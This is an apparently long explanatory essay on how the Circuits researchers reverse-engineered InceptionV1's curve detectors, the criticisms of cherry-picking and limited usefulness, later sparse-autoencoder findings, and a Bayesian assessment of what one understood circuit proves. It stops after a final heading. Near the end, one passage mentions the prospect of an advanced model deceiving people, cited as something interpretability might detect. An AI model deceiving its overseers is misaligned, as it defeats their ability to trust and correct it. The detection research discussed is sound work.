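# The defense of neural circuit case studies as basic science and existence proofs

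## What did the circuits researchers study, and what were they accused of?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behavior by the computations its internal parts carry out. One of its early projects was the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal Distill. From March 2020 into 2021, a group around Chris Olah, who then led interpretability research at the AI company OpenAI, used the series to describe small groups of neurons inside a single image classifier, InceptionV1. Critics objected that work of this kind highlighted the examples that had come out well, and that the results were of little use to engineers. The researchers and their allies answered that one fully understood piece of a network proves that reverse engineering is possible, that natural sciences often begin with detailed case studies, and that practical uses would come later.

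### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and outputs a category, such as a breed of dog. InceptionV1, a 2014 classifier also called GoogLeNet, learned its categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Each of its layers computes new numbers from those of the layer before. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its output, called its activation, measures how strongly a certain pattern is present at a given place in the picture.

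Neuron 379 in the layer mixed3b responds to curved edges in one particular orientation. Its input comes from the previous layer, which contains cruder curve detectors. A cruder detector connects to a detector in mixed3b through a five-by-five grid of 25 weights, one for each position in a small patch of the picture. A weight is a number learned in training. The network multiplies the cruder detector's activation at each position by the weight for that position, then adds up the products. Positive weights excite the later neuron and negative weights inhibit it. To use made-up numbers, if the cruder detector has an activation of 2 at three positions where the weight is 0.5, an activation of 1 at one position where the weight is −1, and 0 everywhere else, the sum is 3 × (2 × 0.5) − 1 = 2, so this input pushes the later neuron up by 2.

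The network adds the contributions of the other neurons in the earlier layer, and a constant. If the total is below zero, the activation is zero; otherwise the activation equals the total. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) put neuron 379's average total at about −200 and found that its activation was above zero in just 11 percent of cases. The network repeats the calculation with the same weights at every position in the picture. This repeated calculation, called a convolution, lets one neuron detect a curve anywhere in the picture.

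A feature is a property of the input that a neuron, or a combination of neurons, responds to, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them, treated as one small computation. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions. Someone who does not know what the variables hold cannot understand the instructions. Olah said this is why researchers often inspected the weights of a network's first layer, whose inputs are the red, green and blue of the image, but almost never those of later layers.

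The group therefore had to understand the neurons first, and it had two main ways of finding out what a neuron responds to. Dataset examples are real images that strongly activate the neuron. A feature visualization is an artificial image that an optimizer adjusts step by step to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah's slides for a tutorial at the 2020 CVPR computer vision conference, gives an example where the second method can settle a doubt left by the first. One neuron fired for photographs of dogs' heads, but it might have been responding only to snouts, or to a kind of fur found on heads. The feature visualization contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged like a head, which favored the simpler explanation that the neuron detects dog heads.

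Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the thread, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) called such neurons a major challenge for their program. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately. Gorton (2024) later studied InceptionV1 again using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a layer's activity into many features. At least some of the neurons that had resisted interpretation turned out to help represent interpretable features.

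### The Circuits thread

Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, all then at OpenAI, wrote the opening essay of 10 March 2020. They thought most interpretability research looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behavior. They wanted to know what they would find if they studied single neurons, and even single weights, closely and spent thousands of hours tracing the connections in one network.

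InceptionV1 has about 10,000 distinct neurons, few enough that a group could hope to work through them all. Olah told 80,000 Hours that concentrating on one model also meant everybody could examine exactly the same network. OpenAI put up a website, Microscope, where anyone could look up a neuron and see what activated it. By the time of the 2020 tutorial, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", including around 80 percent of those in the early layers. The group understood much less of the deeper layers, where neurons respond to more complex things.

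The publishing format followed from this way of working. Distill invited short articles and critical commentary from experts in neighboring fields, and treated all of it as early-stage, exploratory research. A single circuit or family of neurons was a natural topic for one of these articles, though it would have been an odd one for a normal machine-learning paper. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, for instance, covers fifteen neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. Discussion took place in an open chat channel, which had more than 300 members at the time of the tutorial, only about 20 of them active. It had more than 600 members when *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) described how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors.

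Olah and colleagues also had a methodological reason for studying small parts of a network. They argued that it is very hard to make reliably true statements about the behavior of an entire network, whereas a claim about a tiny part of one can be falsified, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens after an edit to its weights. They accepted that such claims cover far less than the behavior people usually care about.

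Some of the researchers the group was writing for took it almost for granted that individual neurons can have meanings. Others suspected that networks rely mostly on texture and other local patterns, and that earlier reports of meaningful neurons were mistaken. Curve detectors seemed like a good test case because they are only a modest step from the edge detectors that almost everyone accepts. Cammarata and colleagues wrote that convincing skeptics "that at least curve detectors exist" would already be a substantial step.

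*Zoom In* set out the larger program in three claims:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and tasks, a claim the authors called universality.

The researchers described all three claims as "deliberately speculative". They modeled them on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, two of which survive in modern biology while the third, on how cells form, was badly wrong. They thought a strong claim could be worth making even if it later failed. They were more confident in the first two claims, which they could support with worked examples from InceptionV1. For universality, they had only what they called anecdotal evidence, a couple of simple features that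 appeared in several vision networks.

### Two criticisms

The first criticism is cherry-picking. A researcher who can choose among thousands of neurons will find some that make sense, and a reader who sees only those cannot tell how typical they are. In October 2020, seven months after the thread began, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too heavily on intuitions drawn from individual examples, and that this risked, and in some cases had already caused, "illusory progress". Morcos (2021) presented the argument at the CVPR conference the following June, in a talk of the same title.

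In July 2022, Räuker, Ho and colleagues explicitly criticized cherry-picking as "harmful and pervasive" in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of over 300 works on the inner structure of networks. They accepted examples as illustrations but objected to judging a method by its best cases. They wanted circuits researchers to explain not only neurons that happen to be easy to interpret but also randomly chosen ones.

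The same survey is a main source for the second criticism, that the research lacked practical use. Räuker and colleagues wrote that many successes of circuit analysis had involved toy models and intensive work by human experts, and that methods would probably need automation before they could improve models in practice. They judged interpretability research "largely unproductive" and asked for tools that help engineers diagnose and debug a system. InceptionV1 was a full-scale classifier in its day, so "toy" describes it poorly. The point about expert labor fits the Circuits thread much better. For *Curve Detectors*, one author sorted more than 800 images by hand to study a single curve detector.

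### Three replies

An existence proof shows that at least one thing of a kind exists. In 2020, this reply took the form of a challenge to understand a whole network, InceptionV1. Olah told the tutorial audience that no one understood any non-trivial neural network, and that if anyone could show that full understanding was possible, even at immense effort, it would "profoundly change dialogue" about such systems. *Curve Circuits*, published in January 2021, presented a smaller result: the group had rebuilt the curve detectors with weights its members worked out themselves. In the 80,000 Hours interview that year, Olah spoke of chunks of networks that researchers understood well enough to write their weights by hand, and called this "a very high standard for understanding systems". Defenders can therefore point to an existence proof for a circuit, which is a separate and far smaller achievement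 than understanding all of InceptionV1.

The founding essay of circuits research already defended the work as natural science. Olah and colleagues observed that their field had no agreed way to judge results, with some researchers wanting benchmarks and others user studies. They proposed instead that researchers study a network much as biologists study an organism, and make claims about it that evidence could refute. They expected critics to call such work too qualitative, and answered with a historical example. By their account, the microscope languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell.

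Four years later, Olah and Jermyn (2024) turned this into a direct answer to the charge of cherry-picking. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, they argued that some patterns are too intricate to be noise or a fault of the instrument, and so count as discoveries "even if they're cherry picked". Hooke's cells would have been real even if he had looked at hundreds of dull things and left them out. They counted the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors among such patterns. Jermyn did not co-write the 2020 essay, and this later argument should not be read back into it.

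In 2020, the circuits researchers mostly declined to be judged on usefulness. They regretted that people so often judged interpretability methods by whether they were useful "rather than whether we're learning true statements", and suggested that circuits might serve as a foundation for knowledge about larger parts of a network. Olah was later more explicit about the promise of practical use. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he conceded that working on small parts made it a struggle to "make this sort of analysis really useful". He estimated that the largest circuit anyone had understood carefully had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He was still optimistic, partly because recurring patterns can simplify the work and partly because people might accept a great deal of labor if the stakes were high enough. As a precedent, Olah and Jermyn cited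 the discovery of cells, which led to practical tools such as counting white blood cells in cancer research, but only over many decades.

The dispute continued after the thread ended. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still judges the field by Leavitt and Morcos's standard. It finds that causal and mechanistic work appears to meet that standard better than other approaches, though most of its hypotheses are only weakly to moderately falsifiable. The appeal to natural science predates both published criticisms, while the explicit answer to the charge of cherry-picking came well after them.

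| Date | Source | Criticism or reply |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Olah and colleagues | Reply in advance: judge circuits as natural science |
| 2020 | Olah | Challenge to understand one whole network |
| October 2020 | Leavitt and Morcos | Criticism: too much reliance on intuition |
| January 2021 | *Curve Circuits* | Hand-built copy of the curve detectors |
| June 2021 | Morcos | Same criticism, at a vision conference |
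| 2021 | 80,000 Hours | Reply: small parts first, usefulness still to be built |
| July 2022 | Räuker and colleagues | Criticism: cherry-picking and little practical value |
| March 2024 | Olah and Jermyn | Reply: striking structure counts even if cherry-picked |
| May 2026 | *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* | Partial credit on falsifiability |

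## How was the curve detector circuit reverse-engineered, and how complete was the account?

The curve detectors are the most closely studied neurons in InceptionV1, and the existence-proof reply rests mainly on them. The Circuits group first expected to understand them in a week, but the work took months, and the one planned paper became three planned papers.

### Ten neurons and four claims

The curve detector family consists of ten neurons in mixed3b, the last of the five layers that the group called early vision. Each neuron responds to a different orientation of curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Curves were practical to study because artificial ones are easy to draw for testing neurons, and because mixed3b is close enough to the input for researchers to trace every connection back to the pixels.

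The researchers defined the curve detector family narrowly, excluding neurons that respond to circles, spirals or S-curves, which contain curves as parts, and neurons that respond to straight lines or sharp corners. InceptionV1 also has simpler curve detectors in the two layers before mixed3b and more in the layer after it, where it becomes less clear which neurons belong in the category. One neuron in that later layer looked like a detector for upward-facing curves with odd responses at two other angles. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so "tilted circle detector" was a better description. The researchers used this neuron as an example of how subjective such labels can be.

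Anyone who calls a neuron a curve detector may be making several claims at once. The group separated four:

- Causality: curves themselves make the neuron fire, as opposed to something that often appears alongside curves.
- Generality: the neuron responds to many kinds of curve, across a wide range of radii, colors, brightnesses and textures.
- Purity: the neuron has no meaningful second function.
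- Family: together, the neurons cover all orientations.

Olah and colleagues supported these claims with seven lines of evidence. Feature visualization, dataset examples, synthetic examples and joint tuning all concern the neurons' responses to images. Feature implementation, feature use and a hand-written circuit depend on the weights.

### How the neurons respond to images

Feature visualization mostly provides evidence about causality. The optimizer adds something to an image only if it raises the neuron's activation, so a curve in the result cannot be there just because curves tend to accompany the real trigger in photographs. For the curve neurons, the result was always a curve, even when the researchers rewarded the optimizer for producing different kinds of image. These neurons are therefore unlikely to respond about equally to curves and to something unrelated, as the neuron for cat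 faces and car fronts does. But the optimizer finds only what activates a neuron most, so a neuron that responds most strongly to perfect curves could still respond weakly to something else.

To check for that, the researchers examined dataset examples from the whole range of activations instead of only the top. They studied neuron 379 in the most detail. Its strong activations are exponentially rarer than its weak ones. The strongest came from curves much like the feature visualization, and the weak ones from curves that were too flat, slightly turned or otherwise imperfect. The researchers also looked at cases where the neuron did not fire, using its value before the network replaces negative values with zero. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines or from images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation.

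Correlation is again a problem with real photographs. Many of the images that most strongly activated neuron 379 showed clocks, and someone who saw only those might have concluded that it detects clocks. The researchers worked out which parts of an image were responsible. They multiplied each earlier neuron's activation at each position by the corresponding weight to get its contribution to neuron 379's total. They then used feature visualization to turn these contributions back into pictures, which showed the curves in the images.

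Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each range of activation. He used four labels: curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image, and opposing curve, which meant a curve more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation. The labels separated cleanly by activation, except that many images he labeled unrelated had made the neuron fire. When the researchers visualized which parts of these images had contributed to the firing, many turned out to contain subtle curves. Cammarata had been looking at curves for so long that he was seeing afterimages and could not tell whether the faint curves were real. The group suggested that in these cases the neuron was better than a person at detecting curves. That may be right, but the check is partly circular. The visualizations depend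 on the neuron's weights, which form a curve, so they would tend to show something curved for any image that made the neuron fire.

Sampling a fixed number of images from each band also overrepresents strong activations, which are very rare. When the researchers weighted the labels by how often each level of activation occurs in ImageNet, most of the images labeled as curves appeared to be ones where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. They attributed this at least partly to labeling errors, since even a small error rate can mislabel many images when there are so many low activations. For the same reason, they did not report what share of all curves the neuron detects.

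The researchers measured how much each level of activation contributes to neuron 379's average activation by multiplying the level by its probability. With made-up numbers, an activation of 500 that occurs at one position in 10,000 contributes 0.05, while an activation of 10 that occurs at one position in 100 contributes 0.1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the neuron's average activation. The researchers considered the measure conservative and attributed the rest to labeling errors and noisy images. A skeptic could reply that 45 percent is a lot to attribute to errors and noise, particularly when one author did all the labeling and covered only one neuron.

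The researchers gained more control over the images by rendering curves themselves, in many orientations and curvatures. Some of these simple drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for ImageNet images, and color and lighting made little difference. The drawings contain no clock faces or fur, so these tests count strongly against the idea that the neurons respond to something that merely accompanies curves.

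The researchers also used drawings to test shapes that are close to curves. An angle produced some response when one of its sides lay along the tangent of the curve, and the response grew with each step as they rounded the corner into an arc. Straight edges, which one can think of as curves of infinite radius, produced a partial response in a narrow range of orientations. The researchers took these weak responses to be a natural extension of how the network computes curves, not a second function.

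To test for joint tuning, the group rotated photographs that activated one of the detectors. The detector's activation followed a bell-shaped curve around its own orientation, and as that activation fell, the next detector's rose. This regular pattern would be unlikely if the ten neurons were unrelated and each just happened to respond to curves. Their coverage was uneven, and a plot of their responses by orientation had two large gaps and some smaller ones. The researchers noted that InceptionV1 also has "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations and help to fill the gaps.

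### Reading the algorithm from the weights

Several of these tests come from visual neuroscience, where researchers can show an animal pictures and record from its neurons. In an artificial network, researchers can also read every connection. The argument from feature implementation relies on this access. If the neurons detect curves, their weights should implement a method for detecting curves. InceptionV1 builds up to the curve detectors over five layers.

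1. The first layer contains Gabor filters, which respond to an edge in one orientation, at a particular place and with a particular side darker.
2. The second layer combines Gabor filters of similar orientation, including pairs with light and dark swapped. The resulting detectors respond to an edge whichever side is darker, and tolerate small shifts in its position.
3. The third layer joins these edges into short shapes. About a quarter of its neurons detect lines, and a few detect tiny curves.
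4. The fourth layer, mixed3a, contains early curve detectors. They resemble the final ones but also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way.
5. In mixed3b, the network combines lines and early curves into the ten curve detectors, which no longer have that weak opposite response.

A detector for the arc at the top of a circle illustrates the last step. The arc rises on the left, levels off in the middle and falls on the right, so the detector needs positive weights from detectors of rising, level and falling lines in those positions. At each point along the arc, it adds up evidence for a line or slight curve tangent to the arc. The weights in InceptionV1 have this structure. Between an early curve detector and a full one in the same orientation, the five-by-five grid of weights contains a curve of strong positive weights surrounded by weights that are slightly negative or zero. If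 the two orientations differ a little, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where the early detector fits the arc better.

Early detectors for the opposing orientation have negative weights at every point along the curve. This inhibition would explain why the weak response to arcs facing the opposite way disappears in mixed3b. Such an arc may slightly activate the early detectors that excite the neuron, but it strongly activates those that inhibit it.

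Reading the weights can reveal errors that tests with images might miss. If a curve detector also fired for a second pattern that was absent from the test images, it should have a group of positive weights unrelated to curves. Olah and colleagues reported no sign of such a group, though they also reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

The argument from feature use is based on the connections from the curve detectors to the next layer. A label can fit what makes a neuron fire and still be a poor guide to how the network uses its output. The later neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved three-dimensional surfaces, and the weights combine curves in the positions that make up those shapes.

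Symmetry made the whole circuit much easier to explain. The ten detectors work in roughly the same way, each rotated relative to the others, and the weights that feed them rotate too. The researchers called this property equivariance. InceptionV1 learned it in training, since the convolutional design forces the network to repeat a computation at every position but not at every angle.

Suppose, as an idealized case, that ten early detectors, evenly spaced around the circle, each connect to ten later ones, giving 10 × 10 = 100 grids of weights. If the symmetry is exact, each grid depends only on the angle between its two detectors, apart from being rotated as a whole. There are only ten such angles, so understanding ten grids is enough to understand all 100. Many of the neurons further back also come in rotated families, and symmetry reduces the amount to explain in the full circuit by a factor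 of about 50. The real copies match only approximately, so an explanation that relies on the symmetry leaves out any differences between them.

### A replacement written by hand

The most demanding test was to rebuild the circuit. Olah and colleagues called the result a "cleanroom" reimplementation, a software term for rewriting a program from an understanding of what it does, without copying its code. Olah did the original work, and Cammarata extended it for *Curve Circuits*. Olah told the tutorial audience in 2020 that the group wrote a small Python program to fill in the weights instead of training a network. The program covered hundreds of neurons over five layers, and the finished network had around 50,000 parameters. Symmetry helps explain how a small program could set so many parameters, because a programmer can specify one pattern and rotate it.

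The researchers then showed drawn curves to both sets of detectors. Across a range of radii and orientations, the hand-written neurons approximated the natural ones. If the researchers' account of tangents and inhibition had left out something essential to detecting curves, the copy should have failed. The copy would be weaker evidence if they hadn't also read the weights, because a programmer could write a curve detector that works differently from the one in InceptionV1. The two pieces of evidence are hard to dismiss together, because the researchers found a method in the weights and showed that it works.

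The natural detectors work in photographs full of color and texture, but the hand-written ones were not robust to either. Cammarata had traced how shape neurons take in more information about texture and color in successive layers. The replacement did not reproduce the resulting tolerance, so it captured the geometry of curve detection but not the full generality the group had claimed for the original neurons. This shortcoming matters least in a comparison on clean drawings.

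A harder test is to put the copy inside a network, where later layers depend on its output. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, a comparison of research on artificial and biological networks, Olah said the group had rebuilt a large chunk of the network and spliced it into a model. Such a swap is best judged by how much of its accuracy the model keeps, because photographs would reveal the copy's weakness with color and texture, which doesn't show up in drawings.

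### What the account left unexplained

The account's most basic omission is the smaller weights. The connections from lines and early curves are the strongest, but each curve detector also has a long tail of weaker connections to other features. Hundreds of these could matter together, even if each has little effect alone.

In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) raised this problem for circuit diagrams in general, though they considered the Circuits work a promising template. Their example was a diagram of a car neuron receiving input from neurons for windows, wheels and car bodies. Such a diagram implicitly ignores every other connection into the car neuron, so they asked what justified that choice and how much of the neuron's activity would remain if the network had only the connections shown.

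Their own method gives a numerical answer by removing whole kernels, the small grids of weights that link one neuron to another, without retraining what is left. For a chosen limit on the number of kernels, it aims to keep the set that minimizes the sum of |f(x) − g(x)| over a collection of images x, where f is the neuron's original response and g is its response in the cut-down network. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the method estimates how much each kernel matters to the neuron and keeps those with the highest scores. For one neuron in the classifier AlexNet, a circuit with 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading up to it still produced activations highly correlated with the original ones.

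This supports the idea that a small part of a network can account for most of what a neuron does. But Hamblin and colleagues also found that neurons differed widely, and some degraded quickly as kernels were removed. In every network they tested, including a version of Inception, selecting kernels by their estimated effect produced better circuits than selecting them by the size of their weights. This raises a problem for the Circuits group's overview of early vision, whose diagrams showed the connections with the largest weights. The experiments did not examine the curve detectors separately. For neuron 379, the equivalent test would keep only the connections that the explanation mentions and measure how much of the neuron's activity remains.

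The weights the group displayed were also slightly simplified. In InceptionV1, the signal from mixed3a to a curve detector first passes through a narrow step that compresses many neurons into fewer channels, and the network then applies a five-by-five grid of weights. The researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together and displayed the product. This makes the pattern readable, but it ignores that the network replaces negative values with zero between the two steps. Olah and colleagues disclosed the simplification and thought the combined view was often useful.

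Fragility is a more serious gap because it concerns the neurons' behavior. When the researchers changed the orientation or curvature of a drawn curve by a barely perceptible amount, the activation sometimes moved by several standard deviations. The account of tangents and inhibition does not predict this, since it implies that a slightly worse fit should weaken the response only slightly. The researchers found the same fragility in other neuron families, as early as the second layer, and suspected that changes to individual pixels could have an even larger effect. Their explanation predicted well which curves a neuron responds to, but was much less accurate about the exact strength of the response.

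The group also didn't favor any one explanation for what it called combing. Curve detectors respond more strongly when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The lines might reflect common objects, such as wheels with spokes and clocks with marks around the rim, or they might help the network detect fur. They might also provide contrast with the direction of the curve. Finally, combing might be a side effect of the way the network builds its detectors. A line detector has to distinguish a single line from a repeating texture, and excitation from perpendicular lines may be a simple way to do that. A complete account of the circuit would presumably settle the matter, since this last explanation is about the weights themselves.

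### The curve detectors that were missing

Superposition turned out to explain the gaps in the coverage of orientations. In superposition, a network stores more features than a layer has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. A curve detector stored this way would not appear as a single neuron, so the group could not have found this explanation by studying one neuron at a time.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for such features. A sparse autoencoder approximates the activity x of a layer as a sum, x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant, each d is a fixed combination of neurons and each f is the strength of one feature. Training penalizes the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at once. For mixed3b, Gorton trained the autoencoder on one branch of the layer, the neurons that use five-by-five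 grids, where earlier work had found most of the curve detectors. The autoencoder had eight times as many features as the branch has neurons.

Gorton then repeated the Circuits group's test with drawn curves. Some of the features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several of the gaps, responding to curves at orientations where no neuron did. The autoencoder also split one of the double curve neurons mostly into three features, one for each of its two orientations and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this last feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. As the penalty increased, the double feature weakened and the two single ones strengthened, as one would expect if the neuron had been mixing two separate curve detectors.

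These findings affect the group's four claims differently. They give no reason to doubt that the ten neurons detect curves, and the close matches add support from a different method. They weaken the claim about the family, because the ten neurons did not cover all orientations by themselves and the full set of curve detectors was larger than the group had described. The description of the circuit was also incomplete, because the group traced connections into ten neurons and the additional detectors have connections of their own.

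The larger family may still be incomplete. Gorton presented the work as a very early report, based on examples instead of a systematic survey. In a later appendix, Gorton trained autoencoders on all branches of mixed3b together and found that many features are spread across several branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 percent of its positive weight in the five-by-five branch. An autoencoder trained on that branch alone will miss features that depend on the others.

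The neuron families also needed checking, because the Circuits group had sorted early-vision neurons into them by hand and admitted that some of the categories were mostly a matter of convenience. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, automated the sorting. The method runs InceptionV1 on 32 versions of each image, made from 16 rotations and their mirror images. A variant of the sparse autoencoder receives the layer's activity for the original image only and is trained to reconstruct the activity for all 32. Each feature it learns therefore describes how the layer responds as the image rotates. This response repeats every 360 degrees for a curve feature but every 180 degrees for a line feature, because a line turned upside down is the same line.

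When Gorton grouped the features by similarity, the clusters largely matched the families that the group had proposed for the layer, and were more distinct than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Part of this result follows from the similarity measure, which counts two curve features as alike if they differ only in orientation. But the measure does not require curves, lines and corners to fall into separate clusters, so their separation supports the hand-made categories.

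More recent work raises the question of whether there is a definite number of curve detectors to find. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. They found ten features, each active over its own range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, with neighboring ranges overlapping. They compared these features to curve detectors because in both cases a set of separate units covers a quantity that varies continuously. The model's average activity for each of 150 counts lay along one continuous, twisting curve (a one-dimensional manifold). The ten features acted as markers along this curve, and the researchers could closely approximate the activity for every count by interpolating between the two or three features active at a time.

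Gorton mentioned evidence that the curve features in InceptionV1 also form a manifold. If they do, the network represents orientation as a continuous ring, and the ten neurons and the features Gorton added are points on it. Researchers who divided the ring more finely would count more curve detectors. A full account of the circuit would have to explain how the network computes a position on the ring as well as how it computes each point.

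## What does one understood circuit prove about neural networks?

One example is enough to prove that something exists, but it is weak evidence that the thing is common. Someone who accepts the account of the curve detectors could draw any of three conclusions from it:

- People can understand at least one circuit that a network learned in training.
- People can understand most of the circuits in a network.
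- People can understand a whole network by putting together explanations of its circuits.

The curve detectors establish only that at least one circuit can be understood. Most circuits, and even whole networks, may also be understandable, but those conclusions need further premises.

### From one circuit to most circuits

The Circuits group read the curve-detection method from the weights and rebuilt it by hand. This proves that people can understand a learned circuit, as long as understanding it does not require explaining it completely.

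The group's stated aim was similarly modest, to persuade skeptics that curve detectors exist at all. It also gave conditions for a bigger conclusion. If every neuron were meaningful, and the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits, there would be a path to reverse engineering entire networks. But the group immediately added that not every neuron is meaningful.

A defender who generalizes from one circuit to most circuits needs some reason to think that circuit is typical. The ten curve detectors make up 0.1 percent of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons, but a sample that small can still be informative if it is random. If people could understand only half of a network's neurons, the chance that they would understand all ten in a random sample would be about one in a thousand, because (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. But the group chose the curve detectors partly because they were convenient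 to study, and the detectors are rotated copies of one another, so understanding all ten is closer to one success than to ten.

Defenders can answer that the group looked at far more than ten neurons, and that by 2020 Olah counted about 3,000 as well understood. There is much less evidence for most of these. The group's overview of early vision covered 1,056 neurons, but the group acknowledged that it had spent only a few minutes on many of them.

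Olah and colleagues also expected progress beyond the circuits they had studied because they kept finding the same abstract patterns, which they called motifs. Understanding a motif, such as the rotated copies in the curve family, helps with every circuit that contains it. If a few motifs cover most of a network, a small number of case studies could explain much of it, but the curve detectors alone are not enough to establish such coverage. Other kinds of network may also be harder to understand than InceptionV1. Olah mentioned in his tutorial that some models trained to play Atari games seemed largely not to learn meaningful features.

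### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a success should raise someone's confidence. Let H be the claim that people can understand most of the circuits in a network, and let E be the success with the curve detectors. Then:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a person starts out 30 percent confident in H and thinks researchers had a 95 percent chance of understanding a circuit this simple if H is true. How confident the person should be after the success depends on how likely it would have been if H is false.

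One rival to H is a strong black-box view, on which the parts of a network have no meaning that people could find. If that view were true, the chance of success would be perhaps 5 percent. Success would therefore raise the person's confidence in H to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035), or about 89 percent.

A moderate skeptic expects simple features near the input to make sense but most of the rest of the network not to. On this view, success had perhaps a 70 percent chance, so confidence in H rises only to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.49), or about 37 percent. Even if H had guaranteed success, confidence would rise only to 38 percent.

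| Test and rival view | Chance of success if H is true | Chance of success on the rival view | Confidence in H after success | Confidence in H after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy circuit, strong black-box view | 95% | 5% | 89% | 2% |
| Easy circuit, moderate skepticism | 95% | 70% | 37% | 7% |
| Hard circuit, moderate skepticism | 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |

The easy circuit was still worth studying, because failing to understand it would have been strong evidence against the optimistic view. But a moderate skeptic would learn more from success on a hard circuit, even though optimists would be less confident of succeeding.

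Skeptics who suspected that networks rely mostly on texture held something close to the strong view, and the curve detectors are good evidence against it. But they should barely change the views of anyone who already expected a vision network to contain a few clean shape detectors.

### Was the task too easy?

Several objections give reasons to think that success was likely from the start. Stephen Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), complained that much of the field's progress came from "streetlight" projects, which study what is easiest to study. In Casper's view, the hard part of reverse engineering is coming up with a hypothesis about what the network does. If a task has an obvious solution, researchers can guess the hypothesis in advance. But engineers use neural networks for problems whose solutions nobody can write down, so success on the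 obvious ones may not carry over. Casper still thought the curve study left little room for plausible doubt about how the neurons it examined work.

The Circuits researchers conceded part of this. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes curve detectors as a natural feature for a vision system, one that biologists had already found in the visual cortex of animals. It is also easy to imagine how a network might build them from edge detectors.

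One reply is that detecting curves in photographs is not trivial. The group called it a difficult and arguably unsolved problem in classical computer vision, and nobody had trained InceptionV1 to do it. This reply is weaker than it looks because the hand-written circuit reproduced only the geometry, which a programmer might have guessed, and not the tolerance for color and texture needed for photographs.

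The high-low frequency detectors are a better answer to Casper. Few people would have guessed that a network needs neurons that detect fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These neurons confused Olah and colleagues at first, but they later concluded that the neurons help find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. Here the hypothesis came from studying the network. The feature is still simple and in an early layer, so it extends the existence proof but gives a moderate skeptic little evidence about the deeper layers.

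Casper also set a more direct test by training two small networks on secret rules and challenging others to work them out. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn took up both challenges. The first network was trained to put an image of a handwritten digit in one class if it was very similar or very dissimilar to a particular picture, and in another class if it fell in between. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found one group of neurons that detected the picture and another that detected its negative. They then replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on another image that was equivalent under their explanation, and the network still gave about 93 percent of its original answers. Casper called this a clear win.

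The second network classified pairs of numbers. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how it worked but did not recover the labeling rule, and they argued that recovering it from the network was infeasible. The network seemed to label each point by interpolating from nearby ones. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk" and saw it as a counterexample to some of the optimism about the field, since a network that interpolates contains no neat algorithm to find. This is a fair warning that explanations may be less tidy than researchers hope, though Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did understand the network. Casper also described both challenges as purely toy problems, so neither result is strong evidence about large networks.

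In an online discussion of a later circuit in a language model, a skeptic pointed out that biologists had long before worked out circuits that toads use to detect prey. Anyone who knew about them, the skeptic argued, should already have expected people to make sense of some neural circuits. A supporter of circuits research doubted that we can infer much about particular results in AI from particular results in neuroscience, and the skeptic agreed that the analogy was weak. The toad circuits can't prove anything about what training produces in InceptionV1, but they can make success with simple circuits less surprising, which moves a reasonable person toward the moderate skeptic's row of the table.

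The supporter also conceded that the results so far fit two forecasts equally well. One is that circuit methods will eventually reveal whether an advanced model is deceiving people. The other is that they will work on easy problems and fail completely on hard ones. By Bayes' rule, results that are equally probable under both forecasts should not favor either.

### Cars in superposition

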